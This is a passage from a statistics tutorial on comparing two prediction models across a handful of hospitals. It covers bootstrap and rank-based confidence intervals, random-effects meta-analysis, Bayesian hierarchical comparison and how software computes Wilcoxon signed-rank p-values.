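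The Hodges–Lehmann estimate, the median of the pairwise averages of the gains, is 0.0205, almost the same as the mean of 0.0207. If F's gain were 0.152, the mean would rise to 0.037 but the Hodges–Lehmann estimate would not change.

The interval contains every candidate value that the signed-rank test doesn't reject. To test a candidate, the researcher subtracts it from every difference and checks whether the results are symmetric about zero. The ends of the interval are always pairwise averages. For six hospitals, the widest interval runs from the smallest average to the largest, −0.004 to 0.052, which is the full range of the data. Its coverage is 96.9%, because it misses the true centre only when all six differences fall on the same side of it, which happens in 2 of the 64 equally likely sign patterns.

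The next interval in runs from 0.001 to 0.0435 and has 93.75% coverage. No interval of this kind lies between it and the full range, so exactly 95% coverage isn't possible with six sites. Software designed to give at least 95% coverage reports the full range, which includes zero, while software that uses a normal approximation may report the narrower interval, which excludes zero.

The rank-based interval assumes that the differences have a symmetric distribution, though not necessarily a normal one. If the differences are skewed, the Hodges–Lehmann estimate falls between the median and the mean. In the unusual-scanner example, the estimate would be close to 0.01 even though the mean gain is zero.

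### The percentile bootstrap

Many machine learning papers use the bootstrap instead. A researcher draws a new sample of the same size from the data, with replacement, so that some sites appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher then computes the mean, repeats this thousands of times, and takes the middle 95% of the means as the interval. (Some papers resample patients within each hospital, which measures a different kind of uncertainty.)

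Six hospitals give only 6⁶ = 46,656 possible resamples, few enough to count them all instead of drawing them at random. The middle 95% of their means runs from about 0.006 to 0.036. Only 28 resamples, or 0.06%, have a mean of zero or below. Researchers sometimes read this share as a one-sided p-value, but the one-sided t-test on the same data gives 0.027, more than forty times as large.

The bootstrap interval is 0.030 wide and the t interval is 0.043 wide. Hesterberg gives two reasons why the bootstrap interval is narrower, and neither is that the bootstrap gets more information from the six differences.

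The resampling treats the six observed differences as if they were the whole population of hospitals, so their variance is the sum of squared deviations divided by 6. A sample tends to be less spread out than its population, so an unbiased estimate of the population's variance divides by k − 1, here 5. Dividing by 6 instead multiplies the standard error by √(5/6), reducing it from 0.0083 to 0.0076. Hesterberg calls this narrowness bias, and it is worst when groups are very small. When Hesterberg taught a course at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, the staff wanted to bootstrap a survey of welfare fraud that had only two people in each stratum, which would have made the standard errors 29% too small.

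The percentile interval also has no equivalent of the t multiplier. For roughly symmetric data, it extends about 1.96 bootstrap standard errors on each side, as if the spread of the differences were known exactly. With six sites, the two faults together make the interval about 30% narrower than the t interval.

If the differences follow a normal distribution, it is possible to work out roughly how often each interval covers the true mean:

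| Sites | t interval | Normal interval | Percentile bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 81% | 75% |
| 5 | 95% | 88% | 85% |
| 6 | 95% | 89% | 87% |
| 10 | 95% | 92% | 90% |
| 25 | 95% | 94% | 93% |

With five sites, a nominal 95% percentile interval misses the true mean about 15% of the time, three times as often as it should. With 25 sites, the choice of interval makes little difference.

Hesterberg writes that the percentile bootstrap interval is too narrow in small samples, so the common view that the bootstrap suits small samples and the t interval suits large ones is "backward."

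### When every site shows a gain

If every paired difference is positive, every bootstrap resample has a positive mean, because a resample contains only observed differences. The percentile interval then excludes zero, no matter how small the gains are or how few sites there are.

Suppose the study had included only hospitals A, B and C, with gains of 0.021, 0.035 and 0.006. Their mean is 0.0207, the same as for all six. There are 27 possible resamples. One contains only C and another only B, and each makes up 3.7% of the total, more than the 2.5% that the method cuts off at each end. The percentile interval therefore runs from the smallest gain, 0.006, to the largest, 0.035, as it always does with three sites and no ties. The t interval for the same three hospitals runs from −0.015 to 0.057.

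Three hospitals do not provide strong evidence, but the percentile interval makes the evidence look strong. The interval excludes zero whenever all three differences have the same sign, which would happen in one study out of four if the two models were equivalent and the differences were symmetric about zero. A researcher who treats an interval that excludes zero as a significant result would therefore report a difference in at least 25% of such studies.

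Wang, Yu and Zhang (2019), in *On the Assessment of Bootstrap Intervals for Samples of Fixed Size*, turn this argument into a general limit. For k normal observations, the coverage of a percentile interval for the mean can't exceed 1 − 2^−(k−1), the probability that the sample has values on both sides of the true mean. The limit is 75% for three observations, 87.5% for four and 93.75% for five. With five sites, a percentile interval therefore can't reach 95% coverage, even at a higher nominal level.

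Drawing more resamples improves coverage only a little. In Wang and colleagues' simulations of 100,000 normal samples of size five, the percentile interval covered the true mean 81.0% of the time with 50 resamples and 83.8% with 5,000, slightly below the rough 85% in the table. The percentile intervals were on average 62% as long as t intervals, which had 95% coverage.

### Coverage in larger studies

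Real differences are not exactly normal, so evidence for the t interval must include non-normal data. Hesterberg compared seven intervals on 10,000 simulated samples at most sample sizes, with 10,000 resamples for each bootstrap interval. For normal data, the t interval did very well in small samples, while the percentile interval did poorly. For exponential data, every interval missed too often on the side of the long tail, but the t interval was still more accurate than the percentile interval in samples of up to about 34 observations.

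André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic test in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, using results from 24 medical imaging tasks. Twelve involved outlining an organ or tumour and twelve involved classifying an image, with 19 trained models for each group of tasks. For each model and outlining task, they fitted a smooth distribution to the model's scores and treated its mean as the true value. They then drew 10,000 samples at each of several sizes and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true mean. With samples of ten images, scored by the Dice coefficient (a measure of overlap from 0 to 1), the t interval contained the true mean 92.5% of the time and the bootstrap intervals 88% to 89% of the time.

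By 50 images, and sometimes by 25, the best bootstrap interval for the mean had become as reliable as the t interval. Skewed scores needed larger samples. A typical task needed about 25 images to reach 92.5% coverage with the Dice coefficient, but about 75 with the distance between the predicted and true outlines. Those distances have long upper tails because a few predicted outlines are badly wrong. Across tasks and metrics, skewness explained about 48% of the variation in how fast coverage approached 95%.

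Each sample in this study contains one model's scores on images from one task, so the unit is the image rather than the site. The results show how the intervals behave with ten observations from a realistically shaped distribution, but not how the differences between two models are distributed across hospitals. Subtracting the baseline's score may remove much of the skew if both models fail on the same images, but there may still be a few sites where only one model fails.

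Owen's survey of quasi-Monte Carlo describes another comparison, from a field with the same small-sample problem. Quasi-Monte Carlo methods estimate an integral by averaging a function over evenly spread points. To measure the error, researchers repeat the calculation with differently randomised points and treat each repetition as one observation. Because each repetition takes computing time, they usually want as few as possible. The comparison covered 2,400 combinations of function, method and size, with 5, 10, 20 or 30 repetitions and 1,000 intervals for each. An interval method failed if its intervals contained the known answer fewer than 927 times, which is clear evidence that its true coverage was below 94%.

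The percentile bootstrap failed in 1,689 of the 2,400 cases (70%), a bootstrap-t interval (explained below) in 81, and the t interval in 3. Owen advises using the t interval with at least ten repetitions. These conditions suited the t interval, since most of the distributions had heavy tails but little skew. Differences between hospitals could well be more skewed, but the percentile interval's faults don't depend on skew.

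### Whether better bootstraps repair the fault

The simplest of several proposed improvements to the percentile interval is Hesterberg's expanded percentile interval, which keeps the same resamples but takes more extreme percentiles. With six sites, it takes the 0.24th and 99.76th percentiles instead of the 2.5th and 97.5th, which gives an interval of 0.002 to 0.043. This makes up for both causes of narrowness if the bootstrap means are roughly normal. Hesterberg found that its coverage was far better than the percentile interval's but still poor at five observations.

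The bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) bootstrap also takes different percentiles, but it uses two numbers to adjust them for bias and skewness. The bias correction depends on the share of resampled means that fall below the observed mean. The acceleration measures how the standard error changes with the mean, and the researcher estimates it by leaving out one site at a time. Both numbers are zero for perfectly symmetric data, so BCa then gives the percentile interval.

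The six hospitals' gains are skewed slightly upward, so BCa uses roughly the 3.5th and 98.3rd percentiles, which gives an interval from about 0.008 to 0.037. This interval is no wider than the percentile interval and lies further from zero. BCa corrects for skew but not for the divisor or the uncertainty in the standard deviation, which are the main problems with six sites.

André and colleagues found that BCa bootstrap intervals had excellent coverage for means and did better than percentile intervals in very small samples, especially with skewed metrics. *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* (Owen, 2025) reports that BCa tends to cover the mean far too seldom in small samples. These findings are compatible because, at ten images, BCa did better than the other bootstrap intervals but still had coverage of only 88% to 89%, and the t interval did better than all of them. André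 and colleagues also found that BCa fails badly for medians, where its coverage falls as the sample grows, so it is a poor choice for a median gain.

The bootstrap-t interval addresses the problem more directly. For each resample, the researcher subtracts the observed mean from the resample's mean and divides the result by the resample's own standard error, which gives a t statistic. The percentiles of these t statistics replace the ones from Student's t distribution. Because each resample has its own standard error, the method allows for how unreliable a standard deviation from six values is.

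For the six hospitals, counting all 46,656 resamples gives percentiles of −3.60 and 2.23, where the t distribution has −2.57 and 2.57. The upper percentile, 2.23, sets the lower end of the interval, and the lower percentile, −3.60, sets the upper end:

- lower end: 0.0207 − 2.23 × 0.0083 = 0.002
- upper end: 0.0207 + 3.60 × 0.0083 = 0.050

The interval is wider than the t interval and extends further above the estimate than below it, as Hesterberg recommends for data with a long upper tail. In Hesterberg's simulations, the bootstrap-t was the most accurate method overall. It did extremely well on normal data, even in very small samples, and was the best method on exponential data by a substantial margin.

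Its weakness is that its length varies a great deal. If a resample contains the same site every time, its standard error is zero and its t statistic is infinite. This happens in only 6 of the 46,656 resamples with six sites, but in 3 of the 27 with three sites. At least one of those three lies on each side of the observed mean. Each makes up 3.7% of the resamples, more than the 2.5% cut off at each end, so the interval runs from minus infinity to infinity. An earlier simulation study that Owen quotes concluded that the method "fails utterly" with three observations. The method had close to the right coverage from four observations upward for most distributions, but its intervals could be very long with fewer than six and varied widely in length with fewer than seven.

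Owen's remedy is to give each observation a random weight from a beta distribution instead of drawing observations with replacement. No observation then drops out entirely, so the interval never has infinite length. Owen found that, in a range of small samples, this version's coverage was closer to 95% than BCa's and its intervals were shorter than those of the ordinary bootstrap-t.

For a moderate number of sites k, formulas approximate the gap between the actual coverage of each method's 95% interval and 95%. Owen's quasi-Monte Carlo survey lists these formulas, which come largely from the statistician Peter Hall. The gap is about 0.117 / k times an expression that depends on the skewness γ and the kurtosis κ, a measure of how heavy the tails are. Skewness and kurtosis are both zero for a normal distribution.

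| Interval | Expression | Coverage at 20 sites, normal | Coverage at 20 sites, skewed (γ = 1, κ = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | 0.14κ − 2.12γ² | 95.0% | 93.9% |
| Percentile | −0.72κ − 0.37γ² − 3.35 | 93.0% | 92.2% |
| BCa | −2.68κ + 3.17γ² − 3.42 | 93.0% | 92.5% |
| Bootstrap-t | −2.84κ + 4.25γ² | 95.0% | 95.0% |

The constants of −3.35 and −3.42, which appear only in the formulas for the percentile and BCa intervals, reduce coverage whatever the shape of the data. Skewness reduces the coverage of the t interval but increases that of the bootstrap-t, which loses coverage when the tails are heavy. This is why the bootstrap-t did worse than the t interval in the quasi-Monte Carlo comparison and better on Hesterberg's exponential data. The formulas are not reliable at five or six sites because they leave out smaller terms that matter there.

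For the six hospitals, the intervals compare as follows:

| Method | Interval | Width | Excludes zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | −0.001 to 0.042 | 0.043 | No |
| Normal | 0.004 to 0.037 | 0.032 | Yes |
| Hodges–Lehmann (96.9%) | −0.004 to 0.052 | 0.056 | No |
| Percentile bootstrap | 0.006 to 0.036 | 0.030 | Yes |
| Expanded percentile | 0.002 to 0.043 | 0.041 | Yes |
| BCa | 0.008 to 0.037 | 0.030 | Yes |
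| Bootstrap-t | 0.002 to 0.050 | 0.048 | Yes |

The methods disagree on whether the interval excludes zero, but apart from the three narrow intervals, whose coverage is known to be too low, their lower ends all lie between −0.004 and 0.002. A gain close to zero fits the data about as well as a gain of 0.04, and no hospital should base its decision on whether the lower end is just above or just below zero.

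### Why no method can guarantee its coverage

Raghu Raj Bahadur and Leonard Savage proved in 1956 that no method can give short intervals for the mean and guarantee 95% coverage if the distribution can have any shape. As Owen explains their result, a method that always covers the true mean at least 95% of the time must also cover every other value at least 95% of the time, so its intervals are useless. This is because a rare site with an enormous gain or loss could always move the true mean without appearing in the sample.

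This result does not apply to metrics with fixed limits. An AUC lies between 0 and 1, so a paired difference lies between −1 and 1, and Hoeffding's inequality uses those limits to give an interval with guaranteed coverage for independent sites, whatever the shape of the distribution. However, André and colleagues found that Hoeffding intervals for image scores were typically more than three times as wide as t intervals. For the six hospitals, the interval is 0.02 ± 1.11, which contains every possible difference between two AUCs.

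## The case for modelling how sites differ

The signed-rank test and the t interval use only the six differences, so Hospital F's gain of 0.052 counts the same whether it comes from 300 patients or 30,000. Corani, Benavoli and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling*, call it simplistic to assume that the differences have equal standard errors, because these usually vary between data sets. Both methods also fail to separate real variation between hospitals from sampling error, so neither gives a range for the gain at a seventh hospital.

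A third group of statisticians would model the two sources of variation separately. Their main tool is random-effects meta-analysis, which medical researchers use to combine results from separate trials. Here each hospital takes the place of a trial.

### The random-effects model

The model splits each observed difference into three parts:

observed difference at site i = μ + uᵢ + eᵢ

The first part, μ, is the average advantage over all sites like these. The second, uᵢ, is the difference between the true advantage at site i and that average, and its variance across sites is τ² (tau squared). The third, eᵢ, is sampling error, with variance sᵢ², where sᵢ is the standard error of the difference at site i. The usual version assumes that uᵢ and eᵢ are normally distributed.

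The analyst has to estimate each sᵢ from patient data. In their three-site sepsis study, Zhu and colleagues drew 2,000 bootstrap resamples of the patients at each site and scored every model on the same resamples, which preserves the pairing. The random-effects model then treats each sᵢ as known. This does little harm when a site has thousands of patients, but the estimate of the standard error is poor when a hospital has only a dozen cases of the disease.

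Suppose the standard error of the difference is 0.015 at each of the six invented hospitals. The variance of the six observed differences is 0.000411, which should roughly equal the sampling variance plus τ², the variance of the true advantage across hospitals. The sampling variance is 0.015² = 0.000225, which leaves 0.000186 as the estimate of τ². The standard deviation of the true advantage across hospitals, τ, is therefore about 0.014 in units of AUC.

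I² is the share of the variance in the observed differences that comes from heterogeneity, here 0.000186 / 0.000411, or about 45%. It depends on the number of patients as well as on how much the sites differ, though readers often take it as a measure of the latter alone. If each hospital had four times as many patients, the standard errors would halve and I² would rise to 77%, but τ, the real variation between hospitals, would still be 0.014.

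Analysts often test for heterogeneity with Cochran's Q. They square each site's distance from the weighted mean, divide by that site's sampling variance and add up the results. Without heterogeneity, Q should be about k − 1. For the six hospitals, Q is 9.1, compared with an expected 5, and the p-value is about 0.10. The test has little power with six sites, so this p-value is weak grounds for setting τ to zero.

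### How much each site counts

The model estimates the average advantage by weighting each site by 1 / (sᵢ² + τ²). If τ is zero, the weights depend only on precision, and large hospitals dominate. If τ is much larger than the standard errors, the weights are nearly equal and the estimate approaches the plain mean. In between, a large hospital gets more weight, but only up to a point, because even a perfect measurement at one hospital gives the advantage only at that hospital.

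Suppose again that hospital E has 3,000 patients and the others have 300 each. Weighting by patients would then cut the average gain from 0.021 to 0.006. If the standard error is 0.015 at the small hospitals, it should be about 0.005 at E. The random-effects model then gives E about 24% of the weight and each of the others about 15%, so the average gain is 0.018.

With unequal standard errors, the estimate of τ depends on the method. In this variant, restricted maximum likelihood (REML), a common choice, gives 0.017, and the older DerSimonian-Laird formula, which is based on Q, gives 0.020. The average gain hardly changes, because τ affects it only through the weights.

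### The Hartung–Knapp correction

The conventional interval for the average, the Wald interval, is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the model's standard error. It treats τ, and therefore the weights, as known exactly. For the six equally precise hospitals, it runs from 0.004 to 0.037, the same as the normal interval, and is too narrow for the same reason.

Joachim Hartung and Guido Knapp proposed a different variance for the average, as did Kurex Sidik and Jeffrey Jonkman independently. With wᵢ for the weights, it is

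Σ wᵢ (observed differenceᵢ − average)² / ((k − 1) Σ wᵢ)

The multiplier comes from Student's t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom instead of the normal distribution. The formula is based on the observed scatter of the sites around the average, so an error in the estimate of τ matters less.

With equal standard errors, the weights cancel and the variance becomes the sum of squared deviations divided by k(k − 1), which is the squared standard error from the paired t-test. The Hartung–Knapp interval for the six hospitals is therefore the same as the t interval, −0.001 to 0.042, whatever the common standard error is. The spread of the six differences already includes both the variation between sites and the sampling error within them, so separating the two can't make the average more precise. The Hartung–Knapp and t intervals differ only if some sites are more precise than others. When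 hospital E has 3,000 patients, the Wald interval is 0.001 to 0.036 and the Hartung–Knapp interval is −0.004 to 0.040.

*Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation* (Noma and Schwarzer, 2026) compared these intervals on 5,000 simulated meta-analyses per setting. Wald intervals covered the true average far too rarely when there were few studies. Three ways of estimating τ gave almost the same coverage, so a better estimate of τ doesn't fix the Wald interval. Hartung–Knapp intervals generally had close to 95% coverage, but slightly less in some settings with very few studies.

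### A range for the next hospital

A new hospital's true advantage is the average plus its own deviation, so a prediction interval has to allow for both the uncertainty in the average and the spread between hospitals. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, proposed the formula that most software offers:

average ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the average, and t comes from Student's distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom. For the six hospitals, the square root is √(0.000186 + 0.000069) = 0.016 and t is 2.776, so the 95% prediction interval is −0.024 to 0.065. Although the six hospitals gained on average, a new one might gain three times the average or lose more than the average gain.

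If the estimates of μ and τ were exactly right, the new model's true advantage would be negative at about 6% of hospitals. The earlier figure of 15% was based on measured scores, which include sampling error. Using the same t distribution to allow for the uncertainty in both estimates raises the 6% to about 13%.

A new hospital that scores both models on its own patients will measure the true advantage there with some error. If the standard error is again 0.015, the range for the measured difference is −0.040 to 0.081. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses*, use this wider kind of interval to forecast what each laboratory in a replication project will find. They note that results vary even when every laboratory follows the same protocol. In one large project, 8 of 16 psychological effects differed significantly between sites.

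More patients at the same six hospitals would narrow the prediction interval for the true advantage only a little. With unlimited patients and the same τ, it would still run from −0.020 to 0.062. Zhang, Do and Lee (2026), in *Improving External Prediction in New Clusters with Mixed-Effects Models*, show that the same limit applies to prediction models themselves. They split the error at a new centre into error in the estimated coefficients, variation between centres and variation between patients. A better-fitted model can reduce only the first. They also cite a review in which 39 of 50 multicentre studies of cardiovascular risk models ignored the grouping of patients by centre.

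### Three sites and one degree of freedom

Zhu and colleagues pooled the results from their three sites with a random-effects model, using REML for τ and Wald confidence intervals for the average. The table gives the index's gain over three existing tools a day after admission to intensive care, again comparing only patients with equal severity scores. APACHE II is another severity score, and lactate is a blood test.

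| Compared with | Gain at each site | Average (95% interval) | I² | Prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity score plus age | 0.189, 0.094, 0.073 | 0.119 (0.049 to 0.188) | 97% | −0.768 to 1.005 |
| Lactate | 0.272, 0.175, 0.171 | 0.206 (0.141 to 0.270) | 95% | −0.616 to 1.027 |
| APACHE II | 0.144, 0.137, 0.142 | 0.140 (0.127 to 0.153) | 0% | 0.054 to 0.225 |

With three sites, there is k − 2 = 1 degree of freedom, so the multiplier is 12.71. In the first row, the square root in the formula is only 0.07. Multiplying it by 1.96 would give a range of −0.018 to 0.256, which a hospital could use. Multiplying it by 12.71 gives an upper end above 1, which is impossible for a difference between two AUCs.

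The interval in the last row is also based on one degree of freedom, yet every value in it is a gain. The three gains over APACHE II are so similar that the estimate of τ is zero, and the formula therefore multiplies only a small standard error. But three sites can agree by luck, so an estimate of zero from them is weak evidence that a fourth would agree as well.

With only three sites, these Wald intervals are probably too narrow. A Hartung–Knapp interval for the first row, with equal weights, would run from about −0.035 to 0.272, which includes zero. For APACHE II it would be slightly narrower than the published interval, because the three sites agree more closely than expected from their sampling errors. The index clearly beat the severity score with age at each site, but three sites are too few to establish its average gain across hospitals in general.

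### Prediction intervals from few studies

The k − 2 rule has little theory behind it. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* describes it as an ad hoc allowance for the uncertainty in τ. If τ were known, the normal multiplier would be correct.

Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, tested this formula and several rivals in 3,024 simulated settings, with between 3 and 100 studies. With three studies, its intervals contained the next study's true effect nearly 100% of the time, because the multiplier is so large. With more studies, coverage dropped below 95%. It was close to 95% again by about 15 studies when heterogeneity was high, but still two or three percentage points short with 100 studies when heterogeneity was low. In a setting that resembled a published meta-analysis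 of seven antidepressant trials, coverage was only 80% to 90%.

A bootstrap method that Kengo Nagashima, Hisashi Noma and Toshi Furukawa published in 2019 did better, with coverage near 95% even from three to five studies. Instead of using one estimate of τ, it draws many plausible values. Noma and Schwarzer take this further in three steps:

1. Draw a value of τ from its confidence distribution, which combines the confidence intervals for τ at every level into one distribution.
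2. Given that τ, draw a value of the average.
3. Given both, draw the true advantage at a new site.

The middle 95% of thousands of such draws is the prediction interval. In their simulations, coverage was at or above that of the 2019 method, and the intervals were usually only slightly wider. For the six hospitals, the method gives about −0.03 to 0.07, somewhat wider than the standard formula's interval. Kronthaler and Held (2025), in *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis based on confidence distributions and Edgington's method*, report a similar result for a related method. That method typically reached 95% coverage with more than three studies, while methods that ignored the uncertainty in τ typically did not.

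These coverage figures are all averages over many meta-analyses, and Mátrai and colleagues show that coverage can vary widely between individual intervals. With five studies and high heterogeneity, 60% of the intervals from the 2019 bootstrap covered more than 99% of the true effects, but a few covered only 20% to 60%, which brought the average down to 95%. An analyst with five sites and one interval can't tell how much that interval covers. The common reading that 95% of future sites will fall inside a published interval is therefore wrong unless the number of studies is very large.

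### The Bayesian version

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior distribution for each unknown quantity and combines it with the data to produce a posterior distribution, which gives the probability of each possible value. Corani and colleagues built a Bayesian model to compare two classifiers over many data sets. It changes the random-effects model in two ways. First, the true differences follow a Student distribution instead of a normal one, so that an unusual data set distorts the estimates less. Second, every unknown has a prior, including the average difference (uniform between −1 and 1) and the spread between data sets (uniform up to a very large limit).

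The model also improves the estimate for each site by shrinkage, which pulls each observed difference towards the average. Each difference keeps a fraction τ² / (τ² + s²) of its distance from the average, or 45% for the six hospitals. Hospital E's loss of 0.004 becomes a gain of about 0.010, and F's gain of 0.052 becomes 0.035. The best guess is therefore that E's loss was mostly bad luck. In a simulation with only five data sets, shrinkage cut the mean squared error of the individual estimates from 0.00036 to 0.00017. The true differences in that simulation lay close together compared with the sampling error, and shrinkage works well under those conditions.

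The most useful addition is the region of practical equivalence, a range of differences too small to matter. Corani and colleagues use ±0.01 for accuracy and say that other limits can be reasonable. On the AUC scale, ±0.01 suits a hospital that would switch models only if the new one ranked at least one more pair per hundred correctly. The analysis then gives the probabilities that the new model is better, equivalent or worse.

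A simplified version of the model, with normal distributions and flat priors, gives the new model about a 73% chance of being better than the baseline at the next hospital, an 18% chance of being equivalent and a 9% chance of being worse. The published procedure instead takes 4,000 draws from the posterior, finds which of the three outcomes is most likely on the next data set under each draw, and reports the share of draws for each outcome. A draw that gives equivalence a 67% chance therefore counts entirely towards equivalence. A reported probability of 0.90 for "better" means that "better" is the most likely outcome in 90% of the draws, and the new model could still do worse than the baseline on far more than 10% of data sets.

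A high probability that the difference lies inside the region of practical equivalence can show that two models are equivalent, which a p-value above 0.05 can't. In one of the simulations by Corani and colleagues, two classifiers differed by a trivial 0.005 on average. With 50 data sets, the signed-rank test rejected the null hypothesis in about 25% of runs. The hierarchical model never gave either classifier a 95% probability of being better, and in about 40% of runs it gave equivalence a probability above 95%. The hierarchical model has lower power for differences just outside the region, although the two methods performed about equally well for differences above 0.02.

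On 54 real data sets, a decision-tree program and a variant of it differed by tiny amounts, mostly in the variant's favour. The signed-rank test gave a p-value below 0.005, but the hierarchical model gave a probability of equivalence of 1.00, even when the equivalence region was halved to ±0.005.

In *Time for a Change*, Benavoli, Corani and colleagues (2016) argue that machine learning should replace significance tests with Bayesian analyses of this kind. Besides the hierarchical model, they offer a Bayesian signed-rank test, which needs no standard errors and doesn't assume that the differences are distributed symmetrically. The test gives the observed differences random weights, calculates how much weight falls on pairs whose average is below, inside or above the region of practical equivalence, and repeats this many times. Its prior is a single imaginary difference that counts half as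 much as a real one.

They also show where a 95% threshold could come from. If a wrong decision is 20 times as bad as no decision, an analyst should declare a winner only when the probability that it is better is above 95%. If a wrong decision is five times as bad, the threshold is 80%.

### How much the prior decides

The main objection to modelling how sites differ is that a handful of sites gives only a very imprecise estimate of τ. For the six hospitals, a 95% confidence interval for τ runs from 0 to 0.047, and the matching range for I² is 0% to 91%. The data are compatible both with an advantage that is the same at every hospital and with one that ranges from large gains to large losses. Noma and Schwarzer found similar uncertainty in two published meta-analyses of six trials each, where the intervals for I² ran from 0% to about 75%.

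When the data contain little information about τ, the results depend more on its prior. An analyst who expects hospitals to be much alike might replace the flat prior on τ in the simplified model with one that puts 95% of its weight below 0.02. The probability that the new model is better at the next hospital would then rise from 73% to 84%, and the probability that it is worse would fall from 9% to 2%. With an 80% threshold, the analyst would declare a winner under the second prior but not under the flat one.

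The prior can matter even with many data sets. Corani and colleagues compared two priors for the heaviness of the Student distribution's tails on 54 data sets. In one comparison, the probability that one classifier was better was 0.87 under the first prior and 0.95 under the second. The prior in the Bayesian signed-rank test made little difference on the same data sets, but its imaginary difference would carry about 8% of the weight on average with six hospitals, compared with 1% with 54 data sets. Higgins and colleagues favour the Bayesian approach for prediction because it allows for every source of uncertainty, but they too list its sensitivity to prior judgements as a problem.

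Defenders of modelling reply that the uncertainty about τ comes from having only six hospitals, and that an analyst who reports only a t interval knows no more about τ. The t interval avoids the problem because it covers only the average effect, not the effect at the next hospital. Modellers can still report it, since it is identical to the Hartung–Knapp interval for the average when the sites are equally precise. Anyone who distrusts priors can use the confidence-distribution methods, which don't need them. Anyone who uses a prior can report the results under several priors, as Corani and colleagues suggest doing for the width of the region of equivalence, or base the prior on earlier comparisons of similar models at many hospitals.

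This reply is convincing for the average and for the general point that a new hospital could see a loss. It is less convincing for the three probabilities, which look precise but can change by ten points or more under another defensible prior. With five or six sites, an 84% probability that the model is better means little unless the analyst also reports the probability under a prior that allows more variation between sites.

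## Which p-values a few sites can produce

The signed-rank test needs neither a prior nor normally distributed differences, but with few sites it can produce only a few p-values. For six sites without ties, the four smallest two-sided p-values are 0.031, 0.0625, 0.094 and 0.156. With five or fewer sites, the two-sided p-value is always above 0.05.

### Counting the sign patterns

If the null hypothesis holds, each site's difference is as likely to be a gain as a loss, so k sites have 2^k equally likely patterns of gains and losses. The strongest result in favour of the new model is a gain at every site, which is one pattern. A two-sided test treats a loss at every site as equally extreme, so the smallest possible p-value is

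2 / 2^k

A Wilcoxon test on four pairs of scores can't give a p-value below 0.125, which is the chance that four fair coins all land the same way up. GraphPad, a statistics software company, uses coins to explain this limit in its help page *Why can't the Wilcoxon matched pair test ever report a P value*.

The size of the gains does not affect this limit. Five hospitals that each gain 0.3 in AUC give p = 0.0625, and so do five that each gain 0.001. In the breast cancer validation, the full model beat the image-only version at all four hospitals, and a signed-rank test on those four results would give p = 0.125.

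The table shows the p-value when every site improves, calculated exactly and with the normal approximation. The continuity correction in the last column moves the rank sum half a unit towards its expected value, because rank sums go up in steps.

| Sites | Exact | Normal approximation | With continuity correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.109 | 0.181 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.068 | 0.100 |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 0.043 | 0.059 |
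| 6 | 0.031 | 0.028 | 0.036 |
| 7 | 0.016 | 0.018 | 0.022 |
| 8 | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.014 |
| 9 | 0.004 | 0.008 | 0.009 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.006 |

A paper that reports p = 0.043 from a two-sided signed-rank test on five sites must have used the normal approximation, because exact p-values for five sites are multiples of 1/16. The two most extreme of the 32 sign patterns have a combined probability of 6.25%, but the corresponding tails of the normal curve contain only 4.3% of its area. A researcher who rejects the null hypothesis at this p-value will do so in 6.25% of studies of equivalent models. That is not far above 5%, but the result is not significant at the level the paper claims.

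The same problem occurs with the six hospitals. Their smaller rank sum is 1, against an expected 10.5 with a standard deviation of 4.77, so z is −1.99 and the approximate p-value is 0.046. The continuity correction raises this to 0.059, and the exact p-value is 0.0625. A software setting therefore determines whether the new model counts as significantly better at the 0.05 level.

When every site improves, the approximation gives p-values that are too small for up to six sites and too large for seven or more. For less extreme results, it quickly becomes accurate as the number of sites grows. In an example with 15 pairs of corn plants from the documentation of SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, the exact p-value is 0.0413 and the approximate one is 0.0409.

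Printed tables of critical values avoid the approximation, but a reader can make a different error by using a table with the wrong rejection rule. At the two-tailed 5% level, Durham University's *Values for the Wilcoxon signed-rank Test* has no entry for five sites and gives 1 for six. Its rule is to reject the null hypothesis when the rank sum is less than the value shown, while Demšar's is to reject when the rank sum is less than or equal to the critical value. A reader who applied Demšar's rule to Durham's table would wrongly reject the null hypothesis for the six hospitals, whose rank sum is 1.

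### What SciPy and R calculate by default

The defaults in common software have changed, so the same scores can give different p-values in different versions.

| Program | Without ties | With ties |
|---|---|---|
| SciPy, current | Exact up to 50 differences | Exact up to 13 differences, approximate above |
| SciPy, older | Exact up to 25 differences | Approximate |
| SciPy, older still | Approximate | Approximate |
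| R 4.6.0 and later | Exact below 50 differences | Exact below 50 differences |
| R before 4.6.0 | Exact below 50 differences | Approximate |

The SciPy documentation for the oldest of these versions lists no exact option, and the continuity correction is off by default. Five gains would therefore have given 0.043 unless the user changed the settings. A later version used the exact distribution for up to 25 observations, but only if there were no ties. Rounding the AUCs to two decimals could therefore have made a result from five sites look significant, because if it made two of the five gains equal, the p-value would have been 0.042.

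When the differences include ties or zeros, current SciPy goes through every sign pattern if there are 13 or fewer differences. Above 13 it uses the normal approximation, which the documentation warns may not be very accurate. Setting the method to "exact" by hand doesn't help, because that option assumes there are no ties or zeros.

R, a programming language for statistics, applies the continuity correction by default when it uses the approximation. Older versions used the approximation for data with ties, so five gains with a tie would have given p of about 0.058, which is not significant. R Project's *Changes in R 4.6.0* lists exact calculation with ties as a new feature of that 2026 release. CRAN (2025), the archive of R packages, compared two versions of R on a set of exercises. In one exercise, an unpaired Wilcoxon test on data with ties gave p = 0.018 by approximation and 0.015 exactly.

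R 4.6.0 also introduced an optional refinement of the approximation, with up to three correction terms from the Edgeworth series. The formula in that release left out a factor, as Dalgaard (2026) notes in *R 4.6.1 is released*, so p-values calculated with this option in R 4.6.0 need recalculating.

### Ties and zeros

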